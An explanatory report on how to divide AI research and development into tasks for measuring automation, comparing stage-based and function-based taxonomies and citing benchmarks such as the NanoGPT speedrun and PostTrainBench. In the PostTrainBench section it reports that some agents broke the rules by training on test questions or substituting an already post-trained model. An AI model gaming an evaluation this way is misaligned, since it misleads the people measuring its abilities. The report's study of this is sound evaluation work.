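# How to classify AI research and development tasks for evaluation

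## What AI research and development consists of, and why evaluators divide it into tasks

Artificial intelligence research and development (AI R&D) is the research and engineering work of designing, training, testing and running AI systems. AI systems now do part of this work, and companies, governments and forecasters want to know how large that share is and how fast it is growing. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on a July 2025 expert workshop, warns that as AI takes over more of the research, people understand and control less of it and have less time to react to the results. To measure AI's share, evaluators have to split the work into tasks and sort the tasks into classes. A taxonomy is an ordered classification based on a stated principle, and the choice of principle affects the measurement.

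There is still no widely accepted account of what AI R&D consists of, which Toner and colleagues attribute to how new the field is and how quickly it changes. Researchers differ even on whether it includes chip design. Toner and colleagues count the design and manufacture of better chips, so far as the chips improve AI. Owen (2024), in *Automation of AI R&D*, an interview study for the research institute Epoch AI, excludes chip design and covers only the daily work of AI researchers and engineers.

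### How developers build a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the development of a leading system in six stages and estimates that developing one from scratch costs hundreds of millions of US dollars. In the first stage, developers and data workers gather an immense number of examples from across the internet, remove duplicates and harmful content, and format the rest so that a model can learn from it.

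In pre-training, the developer feeds billions or trillions of these examples to a neural network, a mesh of simple processing nodes. When the network makes mistakes, the training algorithm adjusts its weights, which are the strengths of the connections between nodes. Pre-training takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. It produces a base model, which contains broad information about the world but needs further work before it suits a particular use.

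Post-training is the work developers do on a base model after pre-training. It takes a moderate amount of computing power and a great deal of human labour. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the base model on a narrower dataset, such as a large collection of radiological images, to improve it in that domain. In reinforcement learning, they reward some outputs and penalise others. The reward may come from human preferences or, for mathematics and code, from an automatic check of the answer. Developers alternate between applying these techniques and testing the model until it meets the specification.

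A capability evaluation tests what an AI system can do. A benchmark is a fixed set of test problems with a common scoring rule, so that anyone can compare models.

After post-training, developers combine the model with other components (a chat interface, filters, web access), release the system, and keep monitoring and updating it. Each time somebody uses the system, the trained model runs on the developer's or a customer's chips to produce an answer, a process called inference. Inference used to be of minor interest to researchers, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that since January 2025 improvements in capability have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation during inference, and less from model size alone. In practice the stages overlap, and developers go back and forth between them.

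An employee's working day looks rather different from this sequence. Suppose a researcher suspects that a change to the network's architecture would let it learn more from the same data. She plans an experiment and writes the code for the change. The code crashes, so she reproduces the error, finds its cause and fixes it. She then needs time on a cluster, a large group of linked computers that train models together, and writes scripts to submit the job and monitor it. While the experiment runs, somebody checks the logs and deals with faulty hardware. Finally, she has to decide whether the result confirms the original idea or has a more ordinary explanation. All these activities appear in the accounts that eight researchers and engineers gave Owen, as does performance engineering, which means getting an established system to use less memory or computation, or to work at a much larger scale.

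Frontier companies tend to split this work between two overlapping roles. According to Toner and colleagues, research scientists form hypotheses, design experiments, interpret surprising results and allocate computing power. Research engineers handle coding, debugging and monitoring, and build datasets and simulated environments. An AI company also has to raise money, hire people, and buy or rent hardware, and a broad definition of AI R&D would include these activities.

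The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that the public and policymakers know little about how companies develop most advanced models, and least about systems that companies use only internally. Anyone who writes a task list from outside a company therefore relies on interviews, published papers and informed guesses.

### Why economists count tasks and not occupations

A task is a unit of work with an input, an output and some test of completion. For example, "Find out why this training job crashes and fix it" is one of the many tasks that make up the occupation of research engineer. Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga (2026), in *Measuring AI's Economic Reach*, credit the economist David Autor's 2003 work with the insight that the task is the right unit of analysis. Machines usually take over some of a job's tasks and leave others unchanged, so the job changes but is rarely automated all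 at once.

In his review of the economic literature, Owen distinguishes several forms that automation of a single task can take. Technology may replace human labour in the task entirely, make workers more productive without replacing them, or lower the skill the task requires so that a less experienced person can do it. Owen places the coding assistants of 2024 in the last two categories, since they seemed to make software engineers more productive, perhaps especially the less skilled. A forecast for a whole occupation, such as "AI will automate research engineers by such a date", would not capture these differences.

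The standard source for task-level studies in the United States is O*NET, a Department of Labor database of about 1,000 occupations. It replaced the Dictionary of Occupational Titles, in which analysts described each occupation separately. The National Research Council's *A Database for a Changing Economy* (2010) recounts critics' complaints that those descriptions lacked a common language for comparing jobs.

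O*NET describes tasks separately for each occupation but also links them to activities shared across occupations. In the 31.0 release, the *Task Statements* file holds 18,838 statements, each belonging to exactly one occupation. The database also includes ratings of task relevance, importance and frequency. A task is "core" if its relevance is at least 67% and its average importance is at least 3.0; other tasks are "supplemental". The ratings come mainly from surveys of people who do the job, but occupation experts provide them where workers are few and scattered (O*NET, 2015). A separate file in the 30.3 release links the task statements to about 2,000 "detailed work activities" that recur across occupations.

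The links between tasks and detailed work activities help separate statements that combine several tasks. Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga give the example of "diagnose and repair heating systems". A computer could in principle do the reasoning needed for diagnosis, but repair requires manual work in cramped spaces, so a single automation score would be wrong about both. Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga pair each task with its detailed work activities, which turns 18,796 statements from an earlier release into 23,850 smaller units, and they rate each unit.

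### Where O*NET fails for AI R&D

The nearest O*NET occupation to a researcher at a frontier AI company is probably "Computer and Information Research Scientists". Its entry on O*NET OnLine lists 15 tasks, the first of which is "Analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software." Epoch AI's *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026) argues that this is far too vague, because almost everything an AI engineer does involves computer software.

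In the architecture experiment described above, for example, planning the change, writing the code, fixing the crash and interpreting the result could all count as analysing problems to develop solutions. If a rater judged that statement "half automated", readers couldn't tell which half. The rest of the entry is largely about general management, including operational budgets, staffing decisions and meetings with vendors. No statement specifically covers watching a training run. The closest is about maintaining network hardware and monitoring networks "to ensure availability to system users", which fits an office IT department better than a training cluster.

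Splitting the task statements into detailed work activities helps with heating systems but not with this entry. O*NET OnLine lists 18 such activities for the occupation, including "Maintain computer hardware" and "Analyze data to identify or resolve operational problems." They have to fit many jobs, so they are no more specific than the tasks.

The database's designers deserve little blame for this because, as Epoch AI points out, they set out to map the whole US economy and did so before large language models existed. The occupation had 40,300 employees in 2024, and its sample job titles range from "Computer Scientist" to "Control System Computer Scientist". Some of the looseness is found throughout the database. *The O*NET content model*, an assessment of the whole database, praises its scope and sampling but finds gaps, duplication and wording that is often vague. Such descriptions are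 good enough for an economist comparing roofers with accountants, but too loose for finding out whether AI can debug a training run without being able to choose the next experiment.

### What forecasters do without a list

Without a good task list, people extrapolate what they can measure. Epoch AI calls this streetlighting, after the man who looks for his keys under the lamp because that is where the light is. One of its examples is the essay Situational Awareness, which extends the growth of "effective compute" five years ahead, to a point where AI supposedly matches a human AI researcher, though that point is chosen largely by feel. Another is the scenario AI 2027, which extends the time horizon, a measure from the evaluation organisation METR. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long a skilled human would need. Epoch AI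 objects that the test tasks behind this measure leave out much of real research, such as coordinating five projects across a million lines of code with no clear criterion of success.

Evaluations of AI R&D developed in the same haphazard way. Owen describes researchers picking tasks that intuitively seemed relevant and building tests around them. In a small example of the problem from his own interviews, two of the eight participants stressed the importance of organising training across many machines, but none of the eight proposed a concrete evaluation for it.

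*How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) found evidence of the same habit beyond AI R&D. The study used a language model to match examples from 43 benchmarks for AI agents (systems that act through tools such as a browser or a code editor) to O*NET's job families and work activities. The examples cluster heavily in the computer and mathematical family, which has 7.6% of US employment. Management, where 88% of the work is digital, accounts for 1.4% of the examples. Wang and colleagues attribute the pattern to "methodological convenience", meaning that benchmark builders favour work with instructions that are easy to state and results that are easy to check.

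AI R&D involves a great deal of programming, but it also involves choosing research directions. It is much easier to check whether a program runs than whether a research direction was worth a month of computing time, so scores can rise steeply on a benchmark that covers only the easily checked part of the job. A task list at least lets readers look up which part that is. Epoch AI also wants to use such a list to track the fraction of tasks that AI automates, to survey researchers on how much AI helps with each, and to sort companies' internal usage logs.

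Epoch AI acknowledges that a list of tasks doesn't measure anything by itself, and that somebody still has to find out how AI performs on each one. Toner and colleagues consider existing benchmarks insufficient for measuring or forecasting automation, but they doubt that better data would settle the debate. People who expect explosive acceleration and people who expect a plateau start from different assumptions about how AI R&D works, and each group could interpret the same data to fit its own view. A shared list of tasks would make this harder to do, but still possible.

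### Three ways to divide the work, and how to judge them

A stage-based scheme sorts tasks by phase of model development, such as pre-training, post-training and inference. A function-based scheme sorts them by their role in the research cycle (deciding, building, running or analysing), as Epoch AI's 2026 list of over sixty tasks does. A skill-based scheme sorts them by the ability they demand, such as coding or research taste (the ability to judge which questions and experiments are worth pursuing). Fixing a bug in reinforcement learning code would go under post-training by stage, building by function and coding by skill.

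How evaluators divide work can greatly change a headline figure. Wang and colleagues calculate coverage, the share of a taxonomy's classes that a set of evaluations touches. The same 43 benchmarks cover 56.5% of the taxonomy when it divides work by occupational domain and 85.4% when it divides work by skill. Skill coverage is higher because one example from a narrow occupation can require several general skills. Both figures are generous, since a class counts as covered if a single example matches it.

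In a good division, every task falls into exactly one class. Overlapping classes lead to double counting. Toner and colleagues find that scientists and engineers both communicate results and study other people's work, so dividing tasks between the two roles creates overlap. Dividing tasks by stage does too, since people write experiment code at several stages. Gaps are harder to notice than overlaps. When Wang and colleagues used a language model to match examples to domains and skills, it found no suitable domain for 8.0% of examples and no suitable skill for 3.7%. A figure computed only from the matched examples would not show these gaps.

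The classes should also stay stable over time so that evaluators can track trends. Stability is hard to reconcile with exhaustiveness because the work keeps changing. O*NET's 31.0 release updated task ratings for 205 occupations and added or revised emerging tasks for 49. AI R&D probably changes faster than most of these occupations, and automation is one cause of change. Epoch AI suggests, for example, that AI systems may never need to write the summary memos that human researchers write for each other. If memo-writing disappears, a rater must decide whether to count it as automated or remove it from the list, and the two choices give different totals. O*NET keeps occupations in place while revising the tasks under them, which is a sensible model for AI R&D because broad classes can stay the same while their tasks change.

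Finally, different raters using the scheme should reach the same result. Wang and colleagues checked 90 of their matches by hand, and two human annotators and the language model agreed in 90.9% of cases for domains and 89.3% for skills. This is encouraging, but reviewing a match that a model has already made is easier than classifying a task from scratch. Raters who agree about where a task belongs may also still disagree about how far AI can do it. Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga cite a 2026 comparison of seven measures of occupations' exposure to AI, in which the measures agreed least about the most exposed occupations. They blame scores that combine the separate questions of whether AI can do the reasoning, whether the task needs a physical body, and whether law or professional rules allow AI to do it.

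## Classifying tasks by stage of model development

In a stage-based scheme with the usual three classes, filtering web text goes under pre-training, designing a reward for reinforcement learning goes under post-training, and making a released model answer faster goes under inference.

The best argument for the scheme is that companies already plan and measure their work this way. Pre-training needs far more computing power than post-training, which matters to forecasters because an AI system that writes code instantly may save little time where every experiment takes days of cluster time, but a great deal where experiments need little computing. Companies also recruit separately for pre-training, post-training and inference teams, so a manager could answer a stage-based survey from the staff list. Each stage also has a measurable output: the base model's prediction error for pre-training,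 the gain on a benchmark for post-training, and the cost and speed of an answer for inference.

The differences in budget are less stable than they look. In *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, Lambert (2026) warns that complete post-training at the frontier is rapidly moving out of reach for groups without large resources, much as pre-training did around the start of 2023. The measurable outputs are more reliable for classifying tasks, and OpenAI has based a policy proposal on one of them.

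### Pre-training loss as a shared measure

In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), chief scientist Jakub Pachocki divides AI development into two stages. First, a developer pre-trains a model on a very large body of text, which creates capabilities that nobody can predict well. Then the developer uses prompting, fine-tuning or reinforcement learning to draw out particular capabilities. Pachocki accepts that new algorithms can blur the line between training phases, but he thinks creating the model remains distinct from the later "targeted elicitation".

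His measure of the first part is perplexity. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Let *p*ᵢ be the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Over a text of *N* tokens, the log-perplexity, or cross-entropy loss, is

*L* = −(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*ᵢ

and the perplexity is *e* to the power *L*. Lower is better, and a model that predicted every token with certainty would score zero. OpenAI computes the figure on its internal codebase, using data held out from training. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and OpenAI's recent models are below 0.8. If the logarithm is the natural one, as is usual, 0.99 means that the model gave the correct token a probability of about 37% (as a geometric average), and 0.76 means about 47%.

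These small differences accompanied large changes in what the models could do. Pachocki reports that a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems, and he expects further transformative capabilities between 0.68 and 0.70, though he does not know which ones. The same measure has worked for every generation, whereas models had mostly exhausted the benchmarks of GPT-3's time by the time of GPT-4. He therefore wants developers to publish comparable figures and agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements. No developer would cross these limits until methods for understanding and monitoring AI had reached a stated milestone.

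Pachocki also applies the division to automation. He thinks a change could come once AI is very good at research on pre-training algorithms, before it can replace researchers at every stage. Discussions of automation usually focus on full replacement and, in his view, miss this earlier change. He considers an avalanche of advances in pre-training algorithms conceivable as soon as 2027. If he is right, an average over all of AI R&D would hide the figure that matters most, which is a good reason for a task list to record each task's stage.

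The main objection is that pre-training loss leaves out progress made after pre-training. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz supports publishing the figures but says they miss "at least half the picture". He finds little difference in pre-training between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 in OpenAI's data, although GPT-5.2 came almost three years later. He concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and from reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. The exception was GPT-4.5, a larger model, and he thinks pre-training began to improve again with GPT-5.3. Pachocki concedes that written reasoning greatly increases a model's capability without lowering its perplexity. An evaluator who tracked only pre-training loss would have reported almost no progress in the years when reasoning models arrived.

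Comparing companies is also difficult because they test on different text and split it into tokens differently. Microsoft could report a directly comparable 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model only because it had access to OpenAI's test set and uses the same tokenizer. For wider comparisons, Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman suggests bits per byte, which measures loss per byte of raw text and so doesn't depend on the number of tokens.

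A more basic problem with using loss to measure automation is that it reflects the quality of a stage's product, regardless of who did the work. OpenAI's loss fell steeply in 2026, and Pachocki attributes this mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and only in smaller part to automation, although AI contributed meaningfully to the design of the latest models. These causes can't be identified from the loss curve alone. To find out what AI can do in a stage, researchers have to give it some of that stage's work to do without human help.

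### Benchmarks for pre-training

The best-known test bed for pre-training is the NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition to train a small language model as fast as possible. The model has 124 million parameters (adjustable weights), and a run ends when its loss on a set of web text falls to 3.28. METR (2026) counts 77 records by 36 contributors between May 2024 and March 2026, which cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speed-up.

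Zhao, Magka and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*, turned 19 of the early records into tasks for AI agents. An agent receives the training script of one record and has to match the next. It may also get hints at three levels of detail: pseudocode, a description in plain language, or a miniature paper on the improvement. The score is the fraction of the speed-up that the agent recovers:

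(old record − agent's time) / (old record − new record)

If people had cut the time from 10 minutes to 8 and the agent reached 9, it would score 0.5. The 2025 agents, which ran on models such as DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, struggled to reproduce known improvements even with detailed hints. Zhao and colleagues regard reproduction as necessary but not sufficient for an autonomous researcher.

In *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), the company Prime Intellect gave agents the harder task of finding improvements themselves. It used a version of the speedrun that counts training steps instead of minutes, and let the agents change only the optimizer (the rule for adjusting the weights), the initial weights, the schedules and some other settings. Two agents did about 10,000 runs in two weeks, using roughly 14,000 chip-hours. Both beat the human baseline of 2,990 steps, and the better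 one, Claude Code with Opus 4.7, reached 2,930.

A larger experiment, Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*, covers 153 runs by 18 models. The agents started from a baseline of 3,290 steps, and Prime Intellect measured how much of the gap they closed to the latest record claim of 2,600, which had not yet been accepted. Fable 5 closed 81.7% of the gap, reaching 2,726 steps. Opus 5 closed 53.6%, GPT-5.6 Sol 35.9% and GPT-5.5 8.1%, reaching 3,234 steps. Yet GPT-5.5 was the other agent in the May experiment, where it got below 2,990. The same model can evidently look strong or weak on the same stage, depending on where it starts and how long it runs.

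Luck is a smaller concern, at least where researchers check for it. The speedrun experiments in *Prime Agent* (2026) only count a record if it is averaged over eight runs with different random starting values. Changing the harness, the software through which a model acts, had little effect on the final records relative to the noise.

The speedrun covers a small part of pre-training. The agents don't collect data, plan a run that will last for months or keep thousands of chips working together. METR calls it an open question how acceleration on the speedrun combines with other parts of the work. But results on the small model sometimes carry over to larger ones. Human contributors to the speedrun invented an optimizer called Muon, and Zhao and colleagues cite later work that found it also helped train much larger models.

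### Benchmarks for post-training

Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) chose post-training for *PostTrainBench* because they consider it a well-defined stage in which standard tests show directly whether a change improved the model. They give an agent a small base model, one target benchmark, internet access, a single H100 chip and ten hours. The agent gets no training data or starter code and chooses its own method. It may not train on the test questions, alter the scoring software or substitute another model. A language model judges the runs, and any run that breaks the rules on test data or model substitution gets the base model's score. Some agents broke these rules by training on test questions or downloading a model that someone else had already post-trained.

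Four base models and seven target benchmarks make 28 combinations. The benchmarks cover mathematics, science, coding, creative writing, health advice and function calling, which means writing correct commands for other software. Rank and colleagues weight each benchmark by the inverse of the gap in score between the base models and the official versions, which the companies released after their own post-training. Competition mathematics, where the companies' post-training added 27.5 points, therefore counts about three times as much as function calling, where it added 83.5.

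In the first results, published in March 2026, the best agent was Claude Code with Opus 4.6, which scored 23.2%. The untrained base models scored 7.5% and the official versions 51.1%. *TrainExplorer* (November 2026) reports the newest scores. Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol reached 36.23%, and the paper's own system, a team of specialised agents running on GLM-5.2, reached 39.02%, both still well below the official versions' 51.14%. The paper's table has no result for OpenAI's GPT-6 models, so it probably understates what the strongest agents could do by November.

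| Trained by | Weighted score | Competition mathematics | Function calling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (base models) | 7.5% | 1.7% | 1.5% |
| Opus 4.6, March 2026 | 23.2% | 5.0% | 75.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, November 2026 | 36.2% | 7.5% | 94.4% |
| TrainExplorer, November 2026 | 39.0% | 11.4% | 92.0% |
| The companies themselves | 51.1% | 29.2% | 85.0% |

The agents now beat the companies on function calling but are far behind on competition mathematics. The comparison isn't quite fair to either side, because the companies used much more computing power but had to produce a general-purpose assistant, whereas the agent prepares a model for one test at a time. The combined score is an average over many narrow tasks, and no agent has to make a single model good at all of them, although Epoch AI's *PostTrainBench* page describes the score as a reflection of broad post-training competence.

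The 7.5% baseline also makes the early agents' results look better than they are. Base models often fail because they don't know the expected answer format. When Rank and colleagues put a few worked examples in the prompt, without any training, the average rose to 18.1%. Opus 4.6 leads that score by only about 5 points, compared with 16 over the original baseline, while the November results are roughly twice 18.1%.

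Researchers' explanations for the remaining gap have little to do with the stage itself. *TrainExplorer* describes agents that settle on one training strategy and then only adjust its details. Claude Code switched strategy 9.5% of the time, compared with 37.5% for the TrainExplorer system. TrainExplorer first searches a library of over 300 papers for possible methods, then changes one component per experiment so that the cause of any improvement is clear. In a test on one base model, the full system scored 37.77%, compared with 32.51% without the planning step and 34.22% without the one-change rule. *Athanor* (2026), which describes a system in which agents run post-training end to end for about $12,000, also identifies the diversity of the agents' ideas as the clearest limit. Choosing what to try and working out why it succeeded are part of research at any stage, so the label "post-training"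 identifies the stage at which the agents fell short but not which part of the research they did poorly.

### Tasks that recur, and tasks that fit no stage

Epoch AI considered organizing its own task list by these three stages but decided against it, partly because many tasks, such as writing code for experiments, would appear under several stages.

A PostTrainBench run, which Rank and colleagues print in shortened form, shows how work recurs across stages of development. Opus 4.5 had to improve a base model's coding. It drew up a task list, searched the web for a dataset and wrote a training script that filtered out test questions. The first training run timed out after almost six hours, so the agent cut the data from about 203,000 examples to 20,000 and tried again. It then traced an error to a missing file, measured the model's score at 28.7%, and used the remaining time for a last run,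 which raised the score to 37.3%. A pre-training researcher does all of this too, apart from the choice of dataset and method.

*Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026) shows more directly that one system can work in both pre-training and post-training. The system takes a research idea, writes the code, runs the experiment and returns the result. The researchers built an environment for each stage, adapting the pre-training one from the NanoGPT speedrun.

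Epoch AI's other reason is that some tasks don't fit naturally into any stage, partly because real training is much more complicated than one phase followed by another. For example, keeping a cluster healthy supports whichever job is running on it, and deciding how to split computing power between pre-training and post-training belongs to neither stage. The stage names can also mislead. In Lambert's outline of modern post-training, developers go through many rounds in which the model generates new answers, a reward model or a language model scores them, and an algorithm updates the weights. Generating answers is inference, so an engineer who makes it faster improves both the released product and the next round of training. Many developers also have an intermediate phase, "mid-training", which has to go in a neighbouring class if the list has only three stages. The names are also recent, and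 "post-training" first became prominent in public with GPT-4's release in 2023.

Stage models that predate large language models had similar problems. CRISP-DM, a guide to data-mining projects that a group of companies published in 2000, has six phases: business understanding, data understanding, data preparation, modelling, evaluation and deployment. Its diagram has arrows pointing backwards as well as forwards, because people often return to an earlier phase after learning something in a later one. Analysts also evaluate a model twice, first for technical quality during modelling and then, in the evaluation phase, for whether it meets the business's goals.

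*Software Engineering for Machine Learning* (Amershi et al., 2019), a study of teams at Microsoft, describes nine stages: model requirements, data collection, data cleaning, data labelling, feature engineering, training, evaluation, deployment and monitoring. Evaluation and monitoring can lead back to any earlier stage, and training can lead back to feature engineering. In feature engineering, people choose by hand which properties of the data a model will use. Large neural networks learn most such features themselves, so making feature engineering one of nine classes would already look dated for frontier AI.

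Both models describe the course of a project, and for that purpose they can list data cleaning three times without harm. But anyone who uses the entries to count distinct tasks will count data cleaning more than once.

### How repetition changes the share automated

Suppose an AI company's work consists of ten activities. Four of them occur in all three stages: planning an experiment, writing its code, fixing bugs and interpreting results. Each of the other six, such as filtering web text in pre-training, occurs in only one stage. A list organized by stage repeats the four shared activities in every stage, so it has 4 × 3 + 6 = 18 entries.

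| What AI automates | Share of the 10 activities | Share of the 18 entries |
|---|---|---|
| Only the four recurring activities | 40% | 67% |
| Only the six single-stage activities | 60% | 33% |

An evaluator who counts activities would say the second case involves more automation, while one who counts entries would say the first does, even though both accept the same facts about AI. Dividing development into more stages makes the distortion worse. With the same ten activities but five stages instead of three, the list would have 26 entries, and automating the four recurring activities would automate 77% of the entries. Coding and debugging are among the recurring activities, and AI has advanced fastest in them, so a stage-based count will probably make AI R&D look more automated than a count of activities would.

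Repeated entries are an error only if they describe the same task. Code for a ten-hour job on a single chip differs from code for a run across thousands of chips, where a mistake can waste weeks. If AI can write the first but not the second, an evaluator needs two entries. Epoch AI similarly splits a task in its own list when AI would plausibly automate its parts at very different times.

Results from two benchmarks suggest that a model's rating in one stage is a poor substitute for a rating in the other. GPT-5.6 Sol scores higher than Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3 on PostTrainBench but does worse than both on Prime Intellect's speedrun. This evidence is weak, because the two tests also differ in time limits, scoring and harness, and each covers only a small part of its stage.

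### Repairing the stage-based scheme

One repair is a grid that classifies every task by stage and by function at the same time. With four functions it might look like this:

| | Pre-training | Post-training | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding | Choose which change to the architecture to test | Choose between fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Choose how much computation each answer may use |
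| Building | Write a new optimizer | Write a filter for training examples | Write faster code for generating answers |
| Running | Watch a run that lasts for weeks | Restart a job that timed out | Keep the public service stable |
| Analysing | Explain a sudden jump in the loss | Find out which change raised the score | Find out why answers became slower |

A finer list of functions, such as Epoch AI's six categories, would add rows. The grid lets an evaluator record that AI writes post-training code well and pre-training code badly, and it shows which work a benchmark leaves out. For instance, the speedrun and PostTrainBench cover nothing in the inference column. But the grid only makes the repetition visible and doesn't remove it. The ten activities still produce 18 entries, so anyone who adds up the entries gets the same misleading 67%. Cluster maintenance also still has no column.

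Another repair is to list each activity once and tag it with every stage in which it occurs. The list then has ten entries, and the overall shares are correct at 40% and 60%. However, the figures for single stages can mislead. Every stage in the example has six activities, four recurring and two of its own. If AI automates only the recurring ones, each stage is 67% automated, but the whole is 40% automated. Both figures are correct, because each stage counts the same four activities, but a reader who saw the three stage figures would expect the overall figure to be 67% too. Listing each activity once also allows only one rating for it, which would hide a difference between pre-training code and post-training code.

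An evaluator could instead create a fourth class for shared work. Each of the ten activities then falls into exactly one class, and cluster maintenance and budget decisions belong in the shared class. In the example, automating the recurring activities makes the shared class 100% automated and the three stages 0%. These figures are consistent, but a reader could conclude from them that AI contributes nothing to pre-training when it writes all the code. In real AI R&D, the shared class would also be very large because it would contain most planning, programming, debugging and analysis, and an evaluator would soon have to divide it by function.

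Stage tags seem the best default, since they prevent double counting and still show where the work happens. The evaluator can split an entry by stage when there is evidence that AI's performance differs between stages, and publish stage figures separately from the total. Whatever the classes, the evaluator still has to decide how much weight each entry gets in that total. Epoch AI chose another principle for its own list, but says that this doesn't make a stage-based list unworkable.

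## Classifying tasks by their function in the research cycle

Classifying tasks by function avoids the repeated entries of a stage-based list, because a task such as writing experiment code belongs to the same class at every stage. Epoch AI developed such a scheme for AI R&D in two works. Owen identified six areas of work from his 2024 interviews, and a 2026 list divides the research cycle into more than sixty tasks.

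### Six areas from eight interviews

Owen began with a short description of the research process by Huang and colleagues, who had built an early benchmark for research agents. They wrote that researchers design and run experiments, analyse the results, and repeat until something works. Owen noted that this omits studying earlier work, sharing findings and managing people. To add detail, he interviewed eight researchers and engineers for an hour each. They described their daily work, said which tasks AI might automate within five years, and commented on some proposed tests for AI agents. Owen then looked for recurring themes.

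Three of the eight people worked, or had recently worked, at large AI companies. Two worked on open-source projects, two were graduate students, and one had joined a start-up after a PhD. Four of the eight had helped develop large language models at frontier companies or on leading open-source projects.

Owen sorted what participants told him into six areas: creating hypotheses, designing experiments, running experiments, analysing results, communication, and studying other work. The first four form a loop. Communication mostly meant informal conversation within a project, and participants often treated papers and documentation as an afterthought. Studying other work usually meant reviewing the literature early on.

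Because there were so few interviews, the areas depend a good deal on who took part. Only two participants described running experiments as a substantial part of their work, but for them it was a serious burden. One kept a large spreadsheet of every planned experiment and when it was due to run. People who worked on small experiments barely mentioned the subject. Owen might have found no such area if he had interviewed eight graduate students, or several if he had interviewed eight engineers from a company that trains on thousands of chips.

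Owen also uses "designing experiments" broadly, to mean turning a plan into a working implementation, including writing and debugging code. Making the plan itself falls under "creating hypotheses".

### What looked automatable in 2024

Owen divided the four areas of the loop into eight tasks and summarised how easily participants thought AI could automate each one. He gave no rating for communication or studying other work.

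| Area | Task | Opinion in 2024 | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creating hypotheses | High-level planning | Harder | Needs deep reasoning and new ideas |
| Creating hypotheses | Detailed planning | Unclear | Participants disagreed about how formulaic it is |
| Designing experiments | Prototype engineering | Easier | Coding assistants were likely to keep improving |
| Designing experiments | Performance engineering | Unclear | Opinions differed on AI's reasoning and reliability |
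| Designing experiments | Debugging | Easier | Fixes are easier to verify, and even simple ones save time |
| Running experiments | Organising distributed training | Unclear | AI's training data lacks many of the details |
| Running experiments | Monitoring training runs | Easier | Often repetitive, though it may need high reliability |
| Analysing results | Analysing results | Harder | Needs deep reasoning about unfamiliar situations |

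Three of the four areas contain tasks with different ratings, and the fourth contains only one task. A single figure for "designing experiments" would average tasks that participants thought AI would soon do with tasks they were unsure about.

The tasks also differ in how much time they take. Six of the eight participants said that planning and choosing hypotheses are extremely important, but their accounts suggest that this takes little dedicated time. All eight described engineering and debugging as time-consuming. If AI took over the work that fills most of the hours, people could still be making most of the choices that determine whether a project succeeds.

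Participants agreed more about the order of automation than about its speed. All of them expected AI to automate mainly implementation work, such as coding and debugging, over the next five years, rather than creating hypotheses or analysing results. Two expected that in that time agents would write code and run experiments from a description in ordinary language. Another thought AI assistance could improve productivity by 20 to 50% at most, and considered even that optimistic.

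Two years later, the optimists look closer to the truth about speed. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyses about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code, from October 2025 to April 2026. In a typical session, people made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it. According to Mint's *Anthropic Reveals How Claude Leads 26% Of Its R&D Work*, Claude led 26% of the company's AI R&D in August 2026, compared with less than 1% in February. These figures are hard to reconcile with the view that AI would mostly help with routine programming. They don't directly refute the 20 to 50% limit, because Anthropic is reporting on its own work and a share of work is not a productivity gain.

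The predicted order has held up better, since people still do most of the planning in those coding sessions. But researchers have begun to use AI for ideas. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) studied 1,819 academic scientists who use ChatGPT. These scientists often ask AI to propose what to investigate when they explore research directions, but when they develop a specific question, they typically supply the idea themselves and ask AI to refine or evaluate it. These findings don't show whether the suggestions are good, but evaluators can no longer leave out hypothesis creation on the grounds that nobody uses AI for it.

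### From six areas to more than sixty tasks

Jean-Stanislas Denain, Joe Kwon and Anson Ho published the longer list in June 2026 in Epoch AI's newsletter, where posts give their authors' views and not necessarily Epoch AI's. They compiled the tasks through literature review and brainstorming, then grouped them into six categories inspired by earlier work. Owen gave them feedback. Envisioning, a website with an entry on the list, gives the categories as Decide, Design, Build, Run, Analyze and Communicate.

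Unlike Owen's areas, these categories separate Design from Build, so a rater can record that AI writes experiment code well but plans experiments badly. They also make Decide a separate category, which leaves room for choices about budgets and priorities that would not ordinarily be called hypotheses. One of Owen's areas, studying other work, has no category of its own. Reading papers presumably belongs with the decision or design it informs, although a researcher who reads to keep up with the field may not have one in mind.

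Each category contains subcategories, which in turn contain tasks. Each task has a description, concrete examples and a rating from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. Each category and subcategory has its own inputs and outputs. For Run, Epoch AI suggests that the input could be a benchmark with its supporting software and infrastructure, and the output a set of final results. The table below applies the same pattern to an experiment on a new network architecture. The entries outside the Run row are illustrations, not Epoch AI's definitions.

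| Category | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Decide | Several ideas and a limited computing budget | One idea to test |
| Design | The chosen idea | A plan with a baseline and a measure of success |
| Build | The plan | Working code |
| Run | The code, a benchmark and the infrastructure | Final results |
| Analyze | The results | An explanation of what happened |
| Communicate | The explanation | A memo that colleagues can use |

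Raters can use inputs and outputs to identify where one category stops and the next begins. Evaluators can also test a category separately by supplying its input ready-made. One of Owen's participants suggested testing analysis this way, by giving an AI system existing experimental data and having it work out how performance changes with scale.

The pattern fits a self-contained experiment best. Run also includes deploying AI systems to the public, and a public service has no final results, because engineers have to keep it working for as long as customers use it.

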